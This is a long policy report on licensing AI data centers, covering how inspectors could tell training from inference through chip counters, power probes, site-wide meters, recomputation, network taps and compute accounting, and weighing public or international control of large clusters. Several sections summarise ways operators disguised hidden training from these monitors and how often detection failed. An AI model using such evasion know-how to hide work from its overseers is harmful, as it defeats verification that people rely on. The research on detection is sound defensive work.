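These designs work best if developers make new models almost entirely by training and use inference only to serve people. Reinforcement learning also uses inference to make new models. A model generates many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, while training on it takes about 6. If a developer generates eight attempts and trains on two of them, generation accounts for 57% of the arithmetic. It accounts for even more of the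 chips' time, because memory slows it down. Slow links would hinder reinforcement learning, since the chips that generate the attempts need regular copies of the updated model.

The bandwidth limits would not prevent the generation of synthetic data, which is text that one model produces to train another. At the speeds Meta published for Llama, the example's 77,000 H100s, divided into about 600 pods, could generate some 400 billion tokens a day using only a seventh of the permitted bandwidth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that generating such data could eventually account for most of the computation used to develop a new model. A license would have to specify whether that computation counts toward the limit on training.

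AI agents can also do research without any training on the chips that run them. They write code, analyze experiments and look for better training methods. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. According to another of its analyses, from November, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. A fixed ceiling in H100-equivalents would therefore have allowed about 1.8 times as much agent work at the end of that year as at the start.

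The usual division between research and inference hides much of this activity. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's inference covers the chips that serve OpenAI's products, so agents that work for OpenAI's own researchers presumably count as research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies report internal inference separately, including coding agents, tests of models, and the attempts generated for reinforcement learning, and that they mark any customer use that later feeds into training. With such records, a license could cap internal inference without limiting service to customers, though a developer might then get around the cap by paying an outside firm to run the agents as an ordinary customer.

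Scher and colleagues focus their agreement on training. They consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that existing models aren't doing dangerous work. In August 2025, they thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer through inference alone. They write that controls on inference "would require more invasive measures". In their view, governments would need such controls once a model could automate a substantial part of AI development.

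That condition looks closer to being met than it did in 2025, because Amodei argued in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The agreement's ban on research into better training methods would make much of this work illegal, but an inspector who checked only for training would miss it.

A more invasive measure is a filter that examines every prompt and answer and reports to inspectors only whether it found forbidden content. The 2025 survey of verification methods estimates that it would add less than 10% to the cost of inference. The filter could miss many forbidden requests and still be useful, because a serious research effort would need a great many. But it would have to cover every chip on the site and examine private conversations. The survey predicts that a ban on a whole subject would be easier to enforce than a ban on its harmful uses, so a filter meant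 to stop AI research would probably also block a good deal of ordinary programming.

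## Whether inspectors can tell what a licensed data center is doing

A license that allows inference and forbids training is useful only if inspectors can tell which one the chips are doing. They have to confirm that the declared work is genuine and that the site does no other work. Finding undeclared work is harder, because an operator who breaks the rules will try to hide it. Most earlier experiments assumed an honest operator. Several in 2026 included cheating, though on far fewer chips than a licensed site would hold.

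### Readings from inside the chip

Nvidia's chips have built-in counters for power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work such as cryptocurrency mining. The runs totaled about 117 chip-hours on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop model to the B200, in groups of up to eight. Their classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of harmless runs.

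Over five rounds, the researchers invented ways to disguise training and then improved the classifier to detect them. To simulate an operator using a new disguise, they tested the classifier on each of 20 families of disguise after leaving that family out of the examples it learned from. Detection fell below 90% for five of the families, and accuracy on the hardest workloads was between 43% and 87%. Training is difficult to hide completely because working out how to correct a model takes about twice as much arithmetic as running it, and the extra arithmetic uses energy.

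The counters reveal nothing about a customer's code, model or data, and reading them doesn't slow the chips. But the readings pass through software that the machine's owner controls. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that special hardware stops the owner from switching the counters off or faking their output. A cloud customer doesn't have that control, so the method is better suited to a provider checking its customers than to an inspector checking the provider.

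### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a sensor that the inspector would own, a current probe clamped around the power cables of a single H200 (a version of the H100 with more memory). They recorded 930 five-second samples covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data.

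Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training as inference in four ways, which slowed the training by between 28% and 69%. They tested each disguise on a detector whose training data included the other three disguises but not that one. The detector caught at least 99% of the training hidden by three of the methods, and between 48% and 88% of the training hidden by the fourth, depending on the model. An extra rule raised the detection rate for the fourth method to at least 98%, but they designed the rule for that disguise, so this result doesn't show how well the detector would catch a new one.

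A detector could instead learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, the model had only 168 million parameters, and the test didn't include an operator who adjusts a disguise after studying the monitor.

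This method depends on complete, uncorrupted reference recordings of permitted work. If the recordings leave out some kind of permitted work, the monitor can raise constant alarms, which at least show inspectors that something is wrong. If the operator has corrupted the recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training. Inspectors can test the monitor by running known training on the chips, but Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every kind of corruption. Inspectors would need to control the recording themselves and repeat it whenever the site's work changed.

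One false alarm in 8.8 hours is excellent for a single chip. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. This estimate is crude because it extrapolates from one alarm, but inspectors could not investigate anywhere near that many. They would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at the same time, which a large training run should cause. It is unclear how well this would work, because none of these experiments used more than eight chips together.

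### One meter for the whole site

Inspectors could use a power meter on the cable that feeds the building to distinguish training from inference without monitoring every chip. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Power draw during inference has no regular rhythm because the mix of user requests keeps changing.

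*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. Using a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only the extreme form of one worked, concealing training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations. Over a full day, the software still detected at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

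These results come from simulated data. The software detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other equipment with a similar cycle can trigger it. The simulated site also devotes 90% of its AI power to one main job, while a forbidden run could be a much smaller part of a real site. One percent of the chips at Colossus 2 could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 19 hours at the training speed Scher and colleagues assume.

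A day of observation may also be too long. Even if the disguise adds as much computation as it did in the small-scale tests, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in five to ten hours. The same cluster would take months to reach Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP, so the meter is much better suited to a high limit than a low one.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper bound on how much hidden computation a data center could have run, whatever its purpose, given its power record. This bound would be useful for a license with a ceiling in FLOP, because an inspector wouldn't have to recognize the hidden work to limit it.

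| Test | What it measured | Overall result | Hardest disguised cases | What inspectors must rely on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in counters on up to eight chips | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy | Counters the operator can't falsify |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with the extra rule | A secure probe |
| Kimpson | Current in one H200 | At least 99.9% of training windows caught | All 188 hidden episodes caught | A secure probe and sound reference recordings |
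| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole site | At least 96% of undisguised runs caught | At least 87% of runs caught within a day | A secure meter and a realistic simulation |

The obvious next step is a trial at a real site with a team that tries to cheat. IFP, an American policy research group, recommends building a fully verifiable data center and having two federal research agencies fund work on verification. A government that wants to license data centers would benefit from running the trial first, because it would learn the false-alarm rate before any company's license depended on it.

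### Recomputing answers and watching the network

Inspectors can check inference more directly by repeating some of it. The operator would keep a record of every request and answer, in a form it couldn't change later. The inspector would pick a random sample, run the same requests through the declared model on a trusted machine, and compare the results. If one answer in a thousand were false, a sample of 3,000 would contain at least one false answer 95% of the time:

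1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95

3,000 answers are a trivial amount of work for a service with a billion users. The inspector has to allow for small mismatches in the comparison, though, because different chips round numbers slightly differently.

Recomputation shows that the answers came from the approved model, but not what the chips did the rest of the time. Comparing the computation behind all the answers with the site's capacity would be too imprecise to be useful for working this out, because real services need many more chips than the computation would require in theory.

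Network taps, which copy or measure the traffic on a cable, would cover some of this gap. In the example of pods of 128 chips, ordinary training sends about 1.5 million times as much data in and out of a pod as serving text does, so even a crude tap could distinguish the two. A tap would miss work that stayed inside a pod. Kimpson and colleagues also say that taps, unlike an outside power meter, require trusting hardware under the operator's control.

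The two methods work best together, because recomputation limits how much hidden information the traffic through a tap can carry. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the remaining capacity for hidden messages below 0.01%. For a pod that sends 85,000 bytes of text per second, that would leave about eight bytes per second, far too little to exchange gradients. The essay suggests governments might need around a year to put such measures in place. Its author guesses that developers would then need at least another year to find training methods that get around them, unless AI sped up the research. These are design estimates, without an error rate from a working system.

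### Chips that vouch for their own work

With attestation, the manufacturer would build a secret key into each chip, and the chip would use it to sign statements about its activity, such as which program it had loaded or how many operations it had performed. An inspector could verify the signature from anywhere. The weakness is that the operator has the chip for years and might extract the key or alter the hardware.

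One proposed design, FlexHEG, is meant to prove negative claims, such as that a chip did not perform certain operations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, it is still at an early stage, so it has no error rate to compare with those in the table. The paper also warns that training and inference may become harder for a classifier to tell apart as their methods converge. Attestation would be less affected, because it identifies the program rather than inferring it from physical traces. For the next few years, though, a license would have to rely mainly on outside sensors and people.

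### Compute accounting

A sensor can show that chips are training a model, but not what the model is for. A developer might be training a more capable successor to its best model, or a filter that blocks requests for bioweapons, and a license could allow the filter but forbid the successor. Compute accounting is meant to distinguish such uses by keeping audited records of how a company divides its accelerator time.

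In the scheme Dean and Larsen published in November 2026, a company would log every job with its chip-hours, chip type, time and user. The log would also include the code and datasets for research jobs, and the model and number of tokens for inference jobs. Because AI agents now start jobs themselves, the entry for each research job would also link to the agent that started it and to any jobs it started in turn.

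The company would then convert all chip-hours to one unit and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also helps safety. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define this category precisely. They argue that the exact line matters little as long as no permitted work has large effects on capabilities, but deciding whether that condition holds takes judgment, and the company would decide first.

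The company would publish the totals in a report, perhaps every two weeks. The report would also explain the method, list discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capabilities category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the computing in that category were really capabilities work, the sample would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If the share were 2%, the chance would fall to 45%. Someone would still have to recognize the project from the company's own description.

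In an illustrative disclosure from a company that isn't slowing down, 64% of computing goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. Safeguards against misuse take 4%, other research takes 4%, and 7% is idle. The remaining 2% serves customers whose usage the company later trains on, and adding it to capabilities research gives 66%. In the example for a company that is slowing down, capabilities work takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

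An outside auditor would check the disclosure, but Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of this scheme could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but nobody has tried the scheme on a company that was trying to deceive the auditor.

Whether 6% is good enough depends on the rule. If the rule limits the share of a company's computing that goes to capabilities, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%. That is far below 66%, so the audit could still show whether the company had slowed down. But 6% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was over 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to exceed the MIRI limit within hours. Compute accounting could therefore support a rule about how a company divides its computing, but it couldn't enforce a low limit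 on individual training runs.

Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks California already requires from large developers, and later move them to financial reports, where false statements carry real liability. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully. It wouldn't stop deliberate deception by executives or a conspiracy they knew nothing about.

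### California's compute bill

On December 7, 2026, three weeks after Dean and Larsen's paper, California state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill to make similar reports compulsory. The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27, is meant to ensure that AI safety keeps pace with innovation, according to Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is among the bill's sponsors.

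A California bill would require large developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the reports, White writes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. The bill would also cap the share of computing that a company may devote to AI systems that build better AI systems, and make the company wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving labs, which he didn't name, and that the cost of the evaluators was undecided.

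The emergency office could also require that a minimum share of computing go to reducing risks. Before imposing any limit, it would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. A company could challenge a limit in court by arguing that the office had not done so, which would protect the company from arbitrary orders but could delay action for months.

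A cap on the share of computing used for capabilities work doesn't cap the amount. If a company's capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, the rate Epoch AI found for computing capacity, a 20% cap would allow 2.6 times as much capabilities work at the end of the year as at the start. To keep the amount constant, the emergency office would have to lower the cap by about a fifth every quarter, to under 8% after a year. Companies could also raise their allowance by buying chips to serve more customers.

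Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill as possibly the best opportunity to slow frontier AI development, although a year earlier he would have feared that it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively. He reports that some OpenAI employees support it, while the commentator Roon has doubts about caps on shares of computing. A companion bill, AB 1, would add embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has already accepted voluntarily. The legislature has not yet considered SB 27, and Becker may change it substantially before any vote.

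SB 27 would regulate developers, not the data centers they use. A developer that rents from four cloud providers would add up its own chip-hours, and evaluators could check that it had left nothing out by comparing its total with the providers' bills. If the bills showed 100 million chip-hours in a month and the developer's log showed 94 million, the developer would have to explain the difference. A facility license could require providers to hand over those totals.

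### What a resident inspector would need

An inspector at a licensed site would need physical access to the machine halls, at any hour and without long notice. The inspector would compare serial numbers with the register of chips, install and seal the probes and meters, and make the reference recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp think outside probes would probably require continuous on-site monitoring by the regulator. Monthly visits wouldn't be enough, since someone has to make sure that nobody has moved a probe.

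The inspector would learn from the logs what each job was supposed to be. No one could read them all, so it makes sense to begin with the largest jobs. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests this approach for restricting autonomous AI research, with inspectors auditing the purpose of the jobs that use the most computing. The audit should also include a few random small jobs, or a company would learn how small a job must be to avoid an audit.

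The inspector would need to read the code and training data for jobs that looked doubtful. The same training program can serve a safety project or a capabilities project, and the difference may show up only in the data or in what the company does with the result. Inspectors would need to be skilled enough to work as AI researchers, and they would be expensive to hire.

Interviews with staff can reveal information that is missing from records. A secret project on 10,000 chips would probably involve dozens of people, such as the engineers who schedule the jobs and those who repair the machines. Inspectors should be able to talk to them alone, and the law should protect anyone who reports a violation. Kimpson and colleagues note that interviews require trusting the staff, so interviews can supplement sensors but not replace them. Many of these people work for the developer, hundreds of miles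 from the chips, so the license would have to give inspectors access to both the developer and the data center's operator.

Nuclear safeguards use a similar mixture of records, seals, cameras and visits. The IAEA compares a plant's accounts with its own measurements of nuclear material, and aims to detect the loss of about eight kilograms of plutonium. Missing material stays missing, so an inspector can still discover the loss a few weeks later. Chips are also easy to count, but a forbidden computation doesn't change the count. Once it is over, the only physical evidence may be a file that fits on a few disks. Unlike nuclear inspectors, who can tolerate some gaps in their records, data center inspectors therefore need an unbroken record of what the chips were doing.

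### Secrets, customers and stolen models

An inspector with this much access could do serious damage. A developer's training code is among its most valuable trade secrets, its customers' conversations may include medical or legal matters, and a copy of the finished model would let a thief skip years of work. Companies would reasonably object to a license on all three grounds.

Outside sensors are less intrusive than reading code, but they could still expose confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which outsiders recovered a model's structure and parameters from physical signals, and other research that reconstructed users' text from a model's internal routing. An inspector's probe might be usable for spying if it recorded too much. But Gargiulo and Kulp's detector worked almost as well when they cut the data to one reading in 256. A license could therefore specify the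 slowest sensor that is adequate for inspection. A meter for the whole building that reads twice a second should reveal far less than a probe on each chip.

The logs could leave out most customer data. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, they would include no transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep them. The auditor would see how many tokens such a customer used, but not their content. This is a reasonable protection for a hospital, but the auditor would know least about the customers with the strictest contracts. A regulator could ask those customers for more proof of identity and ownership without reading anything they wrote.

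Recomputing answers requires a copy of the model on the inspector's trusted machine. The machine could stay inside the data center, and its only outside connection would report whether each answer matched. The operator and the regulator would both have to examine the machine first, since the operator would worry about theft and the regulator about tampering. Inspectors could also read code on the operator's premises, using computers they can't copy files from. Public disclosures could describe the sampled projects in general terms, while the auditor would see the details.

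These precautions protect files better than ideas. An auditor from an accounting firm can sign a confidentiality agreement, as a bank's auditor does, and be sued for breaking it. That remedy would be weaker under the MIRI agreement, because the agency that reviews a developer's code would answer to rival governments. An inspector who learned a more efficient training method could take that knowledge home, where the courts of the operator's country could do little about it. Rival governments would probably accept power meters and network taps long before they let each other's experts read training code.

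## Publicly or internationally run facilities as the only permitted large clusters

If inspectors can't be sure what a company's chips are doing, governments could refuse to license companies and allow only publicly or internationally run large clusters. The MIRI agreement instead leaves data centers in private ownership. The fullest case for public or international control was made about atomic energy, in the first year of the nuclear age.

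### The argument of 1946

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) advised the US State Department to support an international authority that would run every dangerous part of the nuclear industry. The authority would mine all uranium, operate the plants that could make bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Nations and their citizens could do the rest under license, with little inspection. The report is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who led the work.

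*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains why its consultants gave up trying to make inspection work. It gives the example of a reactor that makes plutonium, which can be used in a power plant or a bomb. If a treaty allowed such reactors and banned only the bombs, inspectors would have to find out what each owner did with the plutonium. The consultants thought no inspection system could do this reliably while nations were rivals, and that the ban itself would encourage secret evasion. AI chips raise the same difficulty because a cluster that serves users can also train a forbidden model.

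If the authority alone could run such reactors, anyone else who built one would be breaking the law, whatever the purpose. Other countries could then act without waiting for proof of misuse. The consultants also thought a body that only policed others would soon fall behind the technology and fail to attract good scientists.

A concentration limit already makes it illegal to possess a large undeclared cluster. Under the MIRI agreement, a cluster of 17 H100s outside a declared site is unlawful whatever it computes. Public operation would therefore add little to the search for hidden clusters. Its advantage would be that the authority's own staff would decide which jobs to run at the permitted sites.

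The licensed part of the 1946 plan depended on "denaturing" reactor fuel. The consultants hoped that adding another isotope would let the fuel produce power but keep it from readily exploding. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this highly speculative and say history has not borne it out. Chips that can run models but not train them would play the same role in an AI license, but current inference chips don't limit training enough.

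In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. The authority he proposed could own dangerous plants or only manage them, and no country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Seizing a data center would give less warning, since a government could use a large one to break the MIRI training limit the same day.

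### Why the plan failed

The Soviet Union replied five days later with a proposal that would have kept the veto and made countries destroy all atomic bombs within three months. Only the United States had any. In December 1946, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention ended Baruch's plan in practice, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

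Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan's failure had more causes than it needed. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources at the start, while the United States would have kept its bombs until the end and could have walked away in between. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to strike. Many American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last for years. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb, and the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

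An AI authority would also have to decide which country hands over its chips first. American companies own most of the chips, so the United States would give up far more than China and would want proof of Chinese compliance before handing them over. China would hesitate to reveal its data centers until the United States had transferred its own.

The episode shows how hard it is to create such an authority, although Zaidi and Dafoe warn that it is a single case. It doesn't show how well the authority would have run plants, because it never ran one. Most of the differences they list make AI harder to control than nuclear technology: private companies lead its development, businesses everywhere already use it, and violations are harder to verify. Governments in 1946 had also just seen the damage the bomb did to two cities.

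Countries settled for partial measures and, in 1957, for the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants that others run. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (Signore Galilei, 2026) suggests that targeted enforcement of this kind may be far more feasible for AI than a powerful monopoly.

### What the AI proposals would centralize

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, make the proposal closest to the 1946 plan. A consortium of states would be the only organization in the world allowed to train models with more than a set amount of computation, for which they suggest 10^24 FLOP. It would work at one highly secure site, perhaps in Singapore, or in a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Its researchers would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as the best of 2023, and would make more capable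 ones only if they succeeded. All member states would share the benefits, but only selected experts would have access to the most sensitive research.

Member states would order cloud companies to block training runs above the threshold. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would require no new domestic monitoring, because providers already track the size of training runs. That seems too optimistic, since providers record chip-hours, which don't distinguish training from inference, and a fleet large enough to serve a billion users could pass the threshold within hours. Only the consortium could do large training runs, but private companies could apparently keep their large clusters. *Taking control* (2023) combines the same consortium with a global cap on computing.

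Most proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, are milder, and the two described here would not restrict what a private company may own. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes that European countries and partners such as Canada spend €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion on data centers. The laboratory would work alongside private companies, license models to them and rent out spare computing capacity. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) similarly argues that countries other than the United States and China should pool their computing power.

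In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, makes a more ambitious proposal, in which companies and countries would gradually merge their most advanced work into one civilian project. If the project had a large enough lead, it could take its time over safety. He leaves open how far it would replace existing companies and admits that the idea lacks a detailed plan.

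The most far-reaching proposal, made in 2026, is for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources that would concentrate most of the world's advanced AI chips, for inference as well as training, in a few monitored places, beginning with the largest existing sites. Member states would run the organization's models there for approved purposes and would later regain control of some capacity through quotas. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off a dangerous facility remotely. The MIRI agreement would instead require both the United States and China to consent to a shutdown.

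| Proposal | Who owns the chips | Who may use them | Who decides | Existing private sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | The consortium, at its own sites | Selected researchers; possibly outsiders by remote access | Member states | Continue, without large training runs |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Mainly the laboratory | Its researchers and paying companies | A board of member countries | Continue unchanged |
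| Brundage | Companies and governments, possibly through joint ventures | Participants in the project | Not settled | Join over time or fall behind |
| 2026 organization | Not settled; the organization controls them | Its staff, then member states for approved uses | A strong executive, with checks by members | Come under its control and may merge |

The 2026 organization's executive is modeled on the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, founded in the early 1950s. This precedent supports licensing at least as well as it supports public operation, because the High Authority regulated the coal and steel companies of six countries without taking over their mines and steelworks.

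### CERN, Urenco and fuel banks

CERN shows that countries can jointly fund and run expensive equipment for decades. A treaty gives it a secure legal basis, only governments fund it, and each member appoints one scientific and one political delegate, according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*. But CERN has no legal monopoly, and its founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Its members also don't have to worry that someone will take dangerous technology home from the laboratory. CERN therefore provides almost no evidence that governments would accept exclusive control by a shared facility.

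Urenco, which enriches uranium, is a closer match because its product can be dangerous. The British and Dutch governments own a third each, and German energy companies own the rest. A committee of the British, Dutch and German governments supervises the company under a treaty signed in 1970. Its plant in New Mexico still needs a license from the US nuclear regulator, so part-public ownership hasn't replaced licensing. It also didn't prevent theft. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons program.

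Shared ownership doesn't guarantee access. Iran bought into Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France, in the 1970s but never received enriched uranium from it. A country that gave up its own chips for time on an international cluster would run a similar risk. The IAEA now keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose suppliers cut them off. A reserve of computing power would cost more to maintain, because chips go out of date in storage.

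### How small public computing is

Governments already run large computers, mostly for science and defense. The figures below are rough conversions from published chip counts, and we assume the planned systems will use Nvidia's B200 or similar chips.

| System | Operator | Date | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, UK | University of Bristol | Opened July 2025 | 5,400 |
| JUPITER, Germany | Jülich research center | Opened September 2025 | 24,000 |
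| El Capitan, US | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Opened by January 2025 | 44,000 |
| Solstice, US | Argonne National Laboratory, with Oracle and Nvidia | Announced October 2025 | 230,000 |
| One EU AI gigafactory | A public-private consortium | Planned in 2025 | 230,000 |
| Colossus 2, US | SpaceXAI | November 2026 | 1,475,000 |

Colossus 2 has more than 30 times the capacity of El Capitan, which is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons. The planned systems would narrow the gap but rely on private partners. The US government's main AI program for science is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump established in November 2025, according to the Department of Energy's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026). It is meant to speed up research, which does not require replacing private clusters.

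Europe's more ambitious plans have the same problem of scale. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* calls for some 200,000 GB200 superchips on no more than five campuses, which would take about ten times the investment in the EU's AI Factories program. With two processors per superchip, the total would be roughly 920,000 H100-equivalents, less than two-thirds of the computing capacity of the largest private site in November 2026.

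Public capacity seems much more adequate under a low training limit. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, El Capitan could perform 10^24 FLOP in about six and a half hours and Isambard-AI in about two days. A government could therefore restrict all training permitted by the MIRI agreement to existing public machines. Taking over inference would be harder, because at the end of 2025 OpenAI's inference alone used about twenty times El Capitan's capacity.

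### Whether a public operator would be easier to trust

A company that secretly trained a better model could earn billions from it, while the staff of a public laboratory would gain much less from doing the same. Brundage argues that the most dangerous AI shouldn't depend on a company's profits or on one government's national interest. His point about national interest is important because the 1946 consultants said that rivalry between nations made inspection unworkable. If the United States nationalized its data centers, China would probably trust them less than it trusts Amazon's. National ownership may help a government control its own companies, but only international operation addresses rival governments' fears of each other.

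The strongest practical argument for public operation is that international staff who scheduled every job would know what the chips were supposed to be doing. They wouldn't have to infer it from power readings or investigate thousands of false alarms. The argument is weaker if the host country's engineers maintain the machines, because the country could expel the international staff and have its engineers run something else.

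The operator would also need independent oversight. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974, after years of complaints that it put promotion first. An AI authority whose budget and reputation depended on its next model would face the same temptation to overlook its own mistakes.

An authority could run the sites while a separate inspectorate, with its own budget and access to the logs, checked them. The consultants would reply that inspectors who don't build the technology can't understand it. This argument was plausible in 1946, when few people outside the weapons program knew how to run a reactor. It is less convincing now, because AI research is spread across many companies and universities. Petropoulos and colleagues praise the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, for recruiting technical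 staff quickly, although it has no frontier laboratory.

### Power, delay and theft

A monopoly on the best AI would leave no competitors with comparable systems who might limit the power of its operator, or of a faction or government that captured it. The 1946 consultants meant to spread the authority's plants among countries so that no country would gain a decisive advantage if the agreement collapsed. Placing several AI sites on different continents could serve the same purpose, but each host country would then have a site worth seizing.

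The 2026 organization's minority switch is a more direct safeguard, but it would make AI services less reliable. In an organization of 20 members, six could shut down a facility that millions of people used, perhaps over a trade dispute. A switch that stopped only training would be less disruptive, if engineers could build one.

International bodies also tend to decide slowly. Petropoulos and colleagues would let an executive director overrule other managers and choose the leadership team, while member countries kept ultimate control. Hausenloy and colleagues accept slow progress because they want models built as safely as possible rather than as soon as possible. Delay does more harm if the ban on outside development fails, since a slow authority could then fall behind the people it is supposed to stop. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that centralizing safety research could slow it,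 because many independent groups would probably make faster progress.

They also admit that broad membership conflicts with security. They would isolate the site from the internet, divide staff into groups that know only part of the work, and monitor employees' private lives. As evidence that large projects can keep secrets, they cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. The project largely kept its secret from the American public, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that one of its scientists, Klaus Fuchs, passed information to its main rival, the Soviet Union.

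Private operation isn't secure either. Brundage describes today's data centers as either large and insecure or small and secure. A public project could justify security spending that no competing company would choose. But a single site holding the world's best models would be the most attractive target for spies.

### Buying sites or only running them

Buying the computing capacity at the five largest sites from its current owners would cost roughly $150 billion at the mid-2025 price of about $31,000 per H100. Newer chips are cheaper for the same performance, but the estimate excludes buildings, power equipment and any legal compensation for lost business. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a data center budget of at most about a fifth of that sum. The price would also rise during negotiations because the largest sites are growing quickly.

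A government could take over a facility's operation without buying it, as the Baruch Plan would have allowed. Amazon, for example, would keep its building in New Carlisle and receive rent, while public staff decided which jobs could run. Amazon would presumably want guaranteed payments, since it would otherwise lose money whenever the operator left chips idle. Its technicians would also know the machines better than the new operator, at least for the first few years.

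The US government owns nuclear laboratories such as Livermore, including its El Capitan supercomputer, and hires contractors to run them. This lets the government bring in experienced managers and replace them when a contract ends, without moving the equipment. For AI, though, the most experienced contractors would be the companies the rule was meant to restrain.

Brundage suggests joint ventures in which companies share power and physical security provided by the government but keep separate chips. Such a site would need only one guarded perimeter, but inspectors would still have to find out what each company was computing. Belfield proposes a public-private partnership between the United States and its allies that could carry out the largest training runs. He argues that it could be safer and less adversarial than a project led by big technology companies or a single state. But China would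 be outside the partnership and would have little reason to see its rivals' combined chips as less threatening.

The cheapest mixed form would have public laboratories do all permitted training above a set size and licensed companies run the finished models. Governments would not have to buy the inference fleets, but companies could still use those fleets for forbidden training. The fleets would therefore still need slow links or resident inspectors, and a regulator willing to shut them down.

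## Whether a regulator would revoke the license of a costly data center

A license restrains an operator only if the operator believes it could lose the license. Closing a large AI site would cut off its users, leave its lenders short of money and perhaps deprive the armed forces of a supplier, so an operator may expect the government to back down. No one has held such a license yet, so the evidence comes from economic theory and from how governments have treated other expensive plants.

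### Why the threat weakens once the site exists

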